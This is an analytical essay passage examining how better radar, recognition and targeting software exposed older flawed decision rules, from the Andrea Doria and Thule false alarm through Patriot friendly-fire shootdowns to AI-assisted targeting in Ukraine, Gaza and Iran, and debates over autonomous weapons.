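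Many merchant ships began to carry radar after the Second World War. An officer could detect another ship more than 15 miles away, and many officers saw less reason to slow down. The conference that revised the rules in 1948 warned that a master with radar still had a duty to go at moderate speed, but it added no rules on how to manoeuvre by radar. Collisions between ships that had detected each other became common enough for seafarers to call them "radar-assisted".

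The best-known collision happened south of Nantucket, Massachusetts, on the night of 25 July 1956. The Italian liner Andrea Doria was approaching New York through fog at almost 22 knots, about one knot below its normal speed. The Swedish liner Stockholm was coming the other way at about 18 knots in clearer air. The Andrea Doria's officers first detected the Stockholm about 17 nautical miles away. The ships were closing at 40 knots, so the officers had some 25 minutes to avoid it.

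A radar screen of that period showed where another ship was, but not where it was going. An officer had to work that out by plotting, which meant marking the ship's bearing and distance every few minutes and drawing a line through the marks. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the ships will collide. If the bearing changes, the line shows on which side the other ship will pass and how closely. When ships meet almost head-on, small errors can make the line show the wrong side. A bearing error of two degrees at ten miles shifts the other ship's plotted position sideways by about a third of a mile.

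The Andrea Doria's officers watched the Stockholm's radar echo without plotting it. Captain Piero Calamai concluded that the ships would pass starboard to starboard and turned about four degrees to port to widen the gap. On the Stockholm, third officer Johan-Ernst Carstens-Johannsen plotted the Andrea Doria's echo, concluded that the ships would pass port to port, and turned to starboard to widen the gap. The ships were less than two miles apart when their lights came into view. The Stockholm then turned harder to starboard, and the Andrea Doria turned hard to port, across the Stockholm's bow. The collision killed 51 people, and the Andrea Doria sank the next morning.

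The owners settled in January 1957, before any court had apportioned blame, so nobody has officially reconciled the two crews' accounts. John Carrothers, an engineer, later argued in an unconfirmed reconstruction of the collision that Carstens-Johannsen had believed his radar was on its 15-mile scale when it was on the 5-mile one. If so, an echo he read as ten miles away was 3.3 miles away, which left him five minutes instead of 15.

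Radar was clearly an upstream change, and the gap in the rules predated it. The rules covered what an officer should do when he heard a whistle, but not how to manoeuvre for a ship he had detected only on a screen. Without radar, Calamai could not have turned for a ship that was still miles away in the fog, so poor sensing had kept officers from making this particular mistake. Ships still collided in fog before radar. Liners often kept up their speed in it, and the liner Republic sank in the same waters in 1909 after another ship rammed her in fog. The case is therefore a partial fit, and like the recall files, it can't show how many accidents the technology prevented.

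Governments repaired the rules in two steps. Amendments agreed in 1960, which took effect in 1965, let a ship take "early and substantial action" for another that she had detected but not yet seen or heard. An annex advised officers not to rely on scanty information or make a string of small turns. The regulations of 1972, in force since 1977, made much of this advice binding:

- Rule 6 requires a safe speed that takes account of the radar's limitations, including the range scale in use.
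- Rule 7 requires plotting or an equivalent, and forbids assumptions based on "scanty radar information".
- Rule 8 requires turns large enough for the other ship to notice, by eye or on radar, if circumstances allow.
- Rule 19 tells a ship in poor visibility that detects another ahead by radar alone to avoid turning to port, so far as possible, unless she is overtaking.

Under these rules, Calamai's turn would have been both too small and in the wrong direction. Governments kept the sensor and changed the rules for acting on its data, as Waymo did with its school-bus hotfix. But the first amendments took effect nine years after the collision.

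Modern warships still collide for other reasons. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines the USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. The problem was with the controls, so the case isn't evidence about whether better sensing is dangerous.

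### The Moon over Thule

On 30 September 1960 the first station of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System began limited operation at Thule, Greenland. It was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command history, describes the station's four antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. They swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile would climb through the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would use its position and speed to predict where it would land.

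On 5 October the rising Moon entered the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. At the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado Springs, the system showed alarm level five, the highest at the time.

A pulse radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return:

R = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the delay. This gives the right answer only if the computer matches each echo to the pulse that caused it. The Thule radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles (4,600 km), from which an echo returns in about 31 milliseconds. Echoes from the Moon took 2.6 seconds and looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. The radar had by then sent out many more pulses, and a computer that measures from the latest one gets the wrong distance.

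Suppose the radar sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds (a round number for illustration). Any echo from within 6,000 km returns before the next pulse. The Moon is about 386,000 km away, so its echo returns after 64 more pulses, and its apparent distance is the remainder:

386,000 − 64 × 6,000 = 2,000 km.

That is well within the range where a missile might be. The official histories don't explain the range error, so this account relies on Time's description and ordinary radar physics.

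A weaker radar could have used the same range rule safely, because echoes from the Moon would have been too faint to register. In Ray's summary, the Air Force's 1957 requirement called for the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, with no mention of the Moon.

The computer predicted no impacts, and NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, did the same. The timing also suggested a false alarm. Planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes, so a real missile would not have taken 20 minutes to climb from one fan to the other.

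Popular accounts are more dramatic. Time describes bombers poised on runways, and Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a memoir by a former radar technician at Thule, writes that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain closed for several hours, although NORAD's command centre was then in a building at Ent Air Force Base. Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues mention the percentage or any preparation to retaliate.

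The station was also unfinished. Construction of a tracking radar, which would help filter out false alarms, began only that month. According to NORAD's history, Thule began fully automatic operation on 31 January 1961.

Engineers then devised a permanent fix, which McManus calls the "Moon Gater", to keep lunar echoes out of the computer. When the Moon was due to rise in a radar's sector, the receivers changed frequency every second and a half. A missile's echo would usually return before the next change, but the Moon's came back too late for the receivers to pick it up. The changes left the receivers slightly out of tune, so the engineers had deliberately given up some performance to stop the radar from detecting the Moon, which weaker radars had missed simply because they were weaker.

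Other false alarms followed. Vehicles near the antennas and some maintenance equipment caused electrical interference. Satellites and their fragments then triggered both radar fans at Thule and at the second station, in Alaska. Engineers installed a filter to exclude satellites in July 1961.

The three questions only partly fit the Thule false alarm. The radar was new, but so was the computer that raised the alarm, and no earlier system had applied the same rule with a weaker radar. The false alarm also did no harm, because people had reason to doubt it and the authority to do so.

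### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar detects as an aircraft or one of several kinds of missile. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the logic of its automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, an early-1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that the automatic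 logic was too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| January 1984 | Patriot enters service, with guidance not to use automatic mode |
| From 1988 | Upgrades add a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles |
| 1991 | Crews use automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War |
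| 1991 to 2003 | The Pentagon spends about $3 billion on further upgrades |
| March and April 2003 | Patriots shoot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 |

The 1984 guidance was a policy limit that kept the brittle logic out of use. The missile-defence upgrades gave the Army a reason to lift it, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. This resembles a car company raising a speed cap after fitting better sensors. The upgrades added a real ability, but they also brought an old weakness into use.

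Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of "close calls" with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to wrong classification or identification in automatic mode. He warned the Army about the mode in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

The later Patriot upgrades changed sensing as well as weapons. By 2003 every battery in Iraq and Kuwait had an enhanced radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, which also cites independent experts who said the upgrades had never been fully tested. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also lists improved software and guidance, and a new interceptor, the PAC-3, which destroys a target by hitting it directly.

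### A Tornado classed as a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply, so they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

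The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many such missiles available around the world. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria when it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at the coalition's ground systems during the war. If so, tighter criteria would not have let any such weapon through, though the coalition's planners could not have known that in advance.

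The crew had about one minute to decide. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had not practised recognising false alarms.

Several other safeguards had failed:

- The Tornado's IFF was faulty, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
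- The battery was not loaded with the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's failed identification friend or foe (IFF) system and finds that the Patriot crew followed procedures. The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it also listed those procedures among the causes.

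### An F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people time to check the target again.

In early April, the Patriot system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3 interceptor. With no ballistic missile present, the interceptor's own seeker detected a Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

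In Hawley's account, no one knowingly approved the shot, but Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, according to which an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, creating false targets. He also thought the interceptors' homing was at fault, because two of them had changed course sharply to reach the aircraft.

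If Postol is right about the interference, the radars failed by receiving signals they should have rejected, much as Thule's radar did with echoes from the Moon. More sensitive receivers can make this kind of error worse, but no public inquiry has shown that this happened with the enhanced radar.

### What the inquiries concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited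 heavy missile attacks, not a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

That ratio matters because even a small error rate produces many errors when there are so many friendly aircraft. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had wrongly fired on one sortie in 4,000, it would have shot at about ten friendly aircraft, more than the number of missiles it engaged. It shot down two, or one per 20,500 sorties. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so about 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. A large share of a system's engagements can therefore be mistakes even when its classifier is right about almost every aircraft it examines.

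A radar that tracks more aircraft without identifying them any better creates more chances for such an error. The enhanced radar could have made Patriot more dangerous in this way, but neither the Defense Science Board's summary nor the British one compares the number of aircraft tracked before and after the upgrade.

Patriot fits this pattern only partly. Its sensing had changed before 2003, and its automatic firing logic was older than the upgrades. But the British summary doesn't date the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, so it is unclear whether they came before the enhanced radar or with it. Reports of close calls in 1991 suggest that the problem began before the later upgrades, though after the first ones in 1988. Before 1991, the guidance against automatic mode, a deliberate limit, was the main thing that kept the firing logic from doing harm.

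The Tornado case also fails a simple version of the perfect-perception test. The "very broad" criteria are part of perception because they determine how the computer classifies an object. Correct identification would have saved the Tornado even under the same rules of engagement, since the crew would have had no reason to fire on a friendly aircraft. The rules were also weak in letting a crew fire on an uncertain label, and the British board called them "not robust enough".

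A 2003 Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley reports that the Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This restriction can't protect an aircraft that the computer has classed as a missile, as Patriot did with both the Tornado and the F/A-18. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades.

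### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

Crews can also misidentify an aircraft when their radar is correct, and a better radar would not prevent such mistakes. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's advanced Aegis radar system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending.

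More recent shootdowns may be more straightforward failures of identification. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. Both airmen ejected safely. A Navy investigation published a year later criticised the ship's captain and combat team for poor awareness of nearby friendly aircraft. Accurate identification would have helped if it had reached the people who decided to fire.

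On 1 March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. No one died, and the American and Kuwaiti governments acknowledged friendly fire. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported four days later that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The two explanations would involve different sensors and different people. The magazine could not determine whether the F-15Es' IFF had failed to respond or whether someone had missed the response. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences without naming a weapon.

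Toropin reports that a US aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, and said a full investigation was still under way. The term could mean that a radar gave a false identification, that a pilot misread a correct one, or that a missile switched targets in flight. Better sensing would probably have prevented the first, but not necessarily the other two.

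Nothing investigators have published about the Kuwait and Hormuz shootdowns shows that a sensor upgrade preceded them or that an old firing rule caused them. To find out, investigators would need each weapon's software history as well as its radar and IFF recordings from the minutes before it fired.

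## Reports from current wars on target finding and the decision to strike

An air-defence crew waits for aircraft to come within range, but an attacking force has to find its targets before it can strike them. Finding and checking targets used to take so much skilled work that it limited the number of strikes. Militaries checked targets deliberately but did not intend the work to be slow, so where the slowness spared people, it was an accidental constraint.

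Two kinds of software have eased the limit on finding targets. One runs on a drone and recognises targets without a pilot's help. The other sorts surveillance data into lists of places or people to attack. Both affect steps before the decision to strike, but it is hard to tell whether either brought an old faulty rule into use, because most of the evidence comes from a government at war, anonymous officers or a company that sells the software.

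### A drone that looked for gas tanks

Most attack drones in Ukraine have needed either a pilot, who steers through a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, or coordinates that someone enters before launch. A person therefore had to pick out each target, and the enemy could stop a piloted attack by killing the pilot or jamming the radio. Both armies later added machine vision that locks on to a target in the last stage of the flight, after an operator has chosen it. Until recently, neither side used machine vision at scale for anything beyond this, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026).

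On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

The fullest account is Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Operators programmed the drone, which resembled a model aeroplane, to fly to the petrol station. It had no link to a pilot and used stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Near the station, its software was supposed to choose the exact target by finding a type of object it was trained to recognise, most likely propane tanks. But the drone failed to get round a building and hit a wall first.

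The crash was a guidance failure, separate from the targeting rule. A drone that perceived the wall correctly and steered round it would not have exploded there. Poor perception protected nobody in this case, because an armed drone already in flight does harm when it fails to detect an obstacle.

The targeting rule would have been dangerous even with perfect guidance. As far as anyone has reported, it specified a category of object and included no check for civilians. Under that rule, the drone would have flown into a tank at a petrol station with people around it even if it had correctly perceived the wall, the tanks and every person nearby. This could have killed more or fewer people than the crash did, depending on where they stood and whether the gas exploded. The investigators have described the code but not published it, so it may contain a check that nobody has mentioned.

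Human operators made the most important choice, which was to attack a civilian petrol station, and they didn't need AI to make it. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming at pumps and propane tanks in these trials, as well as at military recruitment centres. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That describes the drone's last step well, but the operators had also selected the station.

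The case therefore doesn't fit the three questions. The recognition software was new, but the rule about tanks presumably came with it, since the rule would be useless on a drone that can't recognise one. And Russian air attacks had already killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians.

### What the investigators examined

Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They give four main reasons for thinking that the drones were autonomous:

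- The drones carried cameras but no antennas.
- About six of them flew together on 6 July, and none transmitted radio signals.
- They contained Jetson Orin computers, made by the American chip company Nvidia, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted, and officials say it held terrain images and code for the types of target to attack.

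The drone had no antennas, so a pilot could not have flown it by radio, but it could have been flying to preset coordinates. Its computer could have been there just for navigation. The code is the only direct evidence that the drone was meant to choose its own target, and only the Ukrainian side has described that code.

Times reporters photographed the computers in the debris of two other drones, and Nvidia identified the computers from the pictures. Meduza points out that the article shows no debris from the fatal drone. That drone crashed before it reached the tanks, so nobody saw it choose one. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. That description seems fair if "documented" means documented by Ukraine.

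### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used autonomous drones to kill soldiers two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the attack to New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck without a human decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the drones killed at least two soldiers.

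Everything known about the test comes from Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since said that Ukraine is testing such weapons in Russian-annexed Crimea, though nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. If he meant this literally, the drones did not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Whoever chose the area made that distinction, by judging that only enemy soldiers were in it. The area's boundary is a policy limit on the operating domain. It protects civilians only while they stay outside, and it does not protect a soldier inside who wants to surrender.

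Weak recognition could be an accidental constraint on a weapon like this. A drone that overlooks someone hiding in a ruined house spares that person, soldier or not, and a better camera might find them. But there is no public account of a later version with better sensors, so nobody can compare the two versions.

Investigators may also struggle in future to distinguish target finding from the decision to strike. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave behind no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some of the drones failed to explode and their makers had not encrypted the memory.

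### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Intelligence staffs had a different limit, which was that they often had more drone footage and intercepted calls than analysts could review. Many possible targets therefore went unnoticed in data the army already had.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023, gave the best-known figures on target finding in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, a new targeting directorate using AI software produced 100 a day, and the army attacked 50 of them a day.

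This apparent 730-fold increase compares the busiest days of a war with a whole year of mostly routine work, and the directorate also employed hundreds of people. In JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022), Kochavi said that across its various arenas the army now produced in a month or two as many targets as it had once produced in a year. That six- to twelvefold increase is probably a better guide to what the new system does outside a war.

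Kochavi also said the army "almost didn't have to build new sensors", because it connected the existing ones to AI. Safety reviewers who check only for new hardware would miss this change.

He argued that the change reduces harm. He said that in one type of strike, Israel can find out which floor of a seven-storey building holds ammunition and destroy it without collapsing the building or hurting civilians. He also claimed that Israel's recent wars in Gaza had killed two civilians for each combatant, compared with seven in other Western wars. These are the army's own figures for wars before October 2023. Even if better targeting cut the ratio from seven to two, an army would kill more civilians in total if it also killed more than three and a half times as many combatants.

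The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 gives the clearest evidence that finding targets had been a limit. Israel first bombed sites from a database it had compiled over years, but these began to run out. The army then used an AI tool called the Gospel to quickly generate hundreds more targets, which let the bombing continue without a break, according to people familiar with the tool cited in an article republished by the NZ Herald. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the army wrote on 2 November that it was using the Gospel to produce targets rapidly.

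Without the Gospel, the army might have bombed less, or it might have kept up the pace by striking places it knew less about. In the second case, a shortage of good targets would not have protected anyone.

More targets also require more decisions about whether to strike. Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign* recounts that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote of a "human bottleneck" in both locating and approving targets. If software speeds up only the locating, targets queue for approval. The army then has to add reviewers, leave targets unused or spend less time on each. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* summarises media reports that the analyst's role had shrunk to confirming the Gospel's output before it went to a commander.

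### Lavender and the army's denial

The most serious allegations concern a second program, Lavender, which reportedly identified people instead of buildings. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in April 2024 after speaking to six intelligence officers. By his account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and the army set a threshold above which it treated men as targets.

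Lavender's list held up to 37,000 names at one point, and the officers said that the army knew the program was only 90% accurate. Fortune (2024) repeats both figures but could not verify them. The 90% probably means that nine names in ten were correct, which would leave about 3,700 people on the list by mistake. It can't mean that Lavender misjudged one civilian in ten, because the list would then have held about 200,000 of Gaza's more than two million people.

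Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, according to Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024). At that pace, one officer working full time could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks, compared with nearly 18 years at an hour per name.

In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine interview about his reporting, Abraham adds that the army allowed a strike on a suspected junior militant to kill up to 20 civilians, and a strike on a senior commander to kill hundreds. He says the army usually attacked these men at home with their families because they were easier to find there.

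The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a written reply to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described what reporters called Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

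The army's statement about its directives doesn't refute the officers' accounts of practice, because an officer under pressure can spend only 20 seconds on an examination that a directive requires to be independent. But the two sides directly contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant, and outsiders would need the program or its records to settle that.

If Abraham is right, a perfect version of Lavender would have left out the 3,700 or so people listed by mistake, but it would not have changed how many civilians the army was willing to kill along with each correctly identified target. That allowance would be a problem even with perfect perception.

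Lavender is still only a partial fit, even on Abraham's account. He says the army loosened its limits on civilian deaths after 7 October 2023, at about the time it began relying on AI to name targets. The permissive rule was therefore new, so poor target finding had not been masking it. The software mattered because it gave the army many more occasions to apply the rule.

### A thousand targets in a day

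American forces use the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data to show commanders where enemy forces are. In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, that was ten times the number possible before Maven.

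The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The opening assault on Iraq was about half the size of the one on Iran, according to experts cited by RTÉ, and the United States carried it out without Maven. The greater change may be in the labour needed to prepare such an attack. According to Rudaw, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 analysts needed six months to prepare 1,000 targets in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026.

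Assuming a 40-hour week, Sankar's numbers work out to 52 to 104 hours of work per target in 2003 and just under five minutes in 2026. He has an interest in making the gain look large, and his 2026 figure may leave out work by people elsewhere in the system. But an analyst who spends five minutes on a building has far fewer chances to notice that it has changed hands than one who spends a week, unless the software checks for that.

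Rudaw also cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included large language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. The campaign struck far fewer. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) gives a similar settled pace of 300 to 500 a day. If Maven could supply 5,000 a day, something other than finding targets limited the campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the time commanders needed to approve strikes.

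### The school in Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. The building had previously been part of a military complex, according to media reports that Al-Monitor cites.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that US officials, speaking to the press, have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

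These explanations are compatible, but they call for different fixes. If the record still described the building as military, the description of the scene was wrong, and a recent image might have saved the children. If someone had warned that it was a school, the people deciding on the strike failed to act on correct information. If reviewers approved the target because it was on Maven's list, the fault lies in how they used the software. Even then, Palantir could be right in a narrow sense, because a program can work as designed and still pass on an outdated record.

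Militaries made such mistakes before they had this kind of AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old site. So the error in Minab could have happened without AI. But AI may have led to more such errors by increasing the number of strikes.

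The three questions do not yet settle the Minab case. Maven was an upstream change, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether targets were already being struck on old records without a fresh look before Maven, or whether the slower process would have caught this mistake. The most useful evidence would be the date of the last image of the building, what Maven displayed about the building, and how long the reviewer spent on it.

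### Objections that better sensors remove

Long before these wars, philosophers and engineers were arguing about whether machines could tell civilians from combatants. Some of their objections apply only while sensors are poor.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that robots lacked sensors and vision software good enough to tell civilians from fighters, or to recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering. He also argued that programmers had no definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into code, and that robots lacked the common sense to understand what was going on around them.

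Only the first objection is about sensing. Recognition software has improved enormously since 2012, and a future system may well overcome that objection completely. The second objection would remain, because a drone could detect every person at a petrol station and still have no rule for sparing them.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, expected better sensing to save lives. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots would eventually have better battlefield sensors than humans. Robots also don't need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when unsure. A soldier who fears for his life may shoot first, as the Patriot crew did when they mistook a Tornado for a missile in 2003.

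Arkin's prediction, however, depends on both sensors and the "ethical governor" he proposed, software that blocks an attack unless it satisfies coded legal and military rules. As far as anyone has reported, the Zaporizhzhia drone had a recogniser but no governor. Some experts who spoke to Kramer still thought that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. Their argument is reasonable when a drone replaces a shell that someone would have fired anyway, but much weaker when the drone makes possible an attack that nobody could have carried out before.

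Ramos (2026) raises a more recent objection in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised them to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them, because they lack judgment, not data.

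Ramos's own story supports this only in part. He had human judgment and made the mistake because his information was wrong, and he accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have prevented it. His better example is a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. If all four look the same from outside, no camera can tell them apart, however sharp its picture. In Blackwell's terms, the true state *z* includes the child's intention, and the signal *y* may carry no information about it. A human soldier faces the same problem, though one who knows the village may have other clues.

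In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. He considered whether that could be the programmer, the commander or the machine when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. The programmer may have warned that the machine was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Perfect sensors might make such deaths rarer, but it would be just as hard to hold someone responsible for each one.

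Some lawyers reply that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes this position and finds it inadequate when the drone is out of contact. In Zaporizhzhia, people sent a warhead to a civilian petrol station, so it is easy to identify what they did wrong. The position is harder to apply to a commander who sends drones into an area he reasonably believes is empty of civilians.

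Keeping a person in the process doesn't fully answer Sparrow's objection either. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds is formally responsible, but may know little more about the target than someone who launches an autonomous drone.

| Objection | Would better sensing remove it? |
|---|---|
| Sharkey: machines can't see who is a civilian | Yes |
| Sharkey: no usable definition of a civilian | No |
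| Sharkey: machines lack common sense | No, this needs better reasoning |
| Ramos: machines can't judge intentions | Only where intentions show |
| Sparrow: nobody is responsible | No |

If a government keeps a weapon out of service only because the weapon can't recognise civilians, that limit is sound policy, but it will last only until a good enough camera is available. Sharkey's other two objections would then matter more, because the weapon would be in use.

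### Anthropic's reasons

The AI company Anthropic gave a mixture of such reasons in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted AI companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in selecting and engaging targets.

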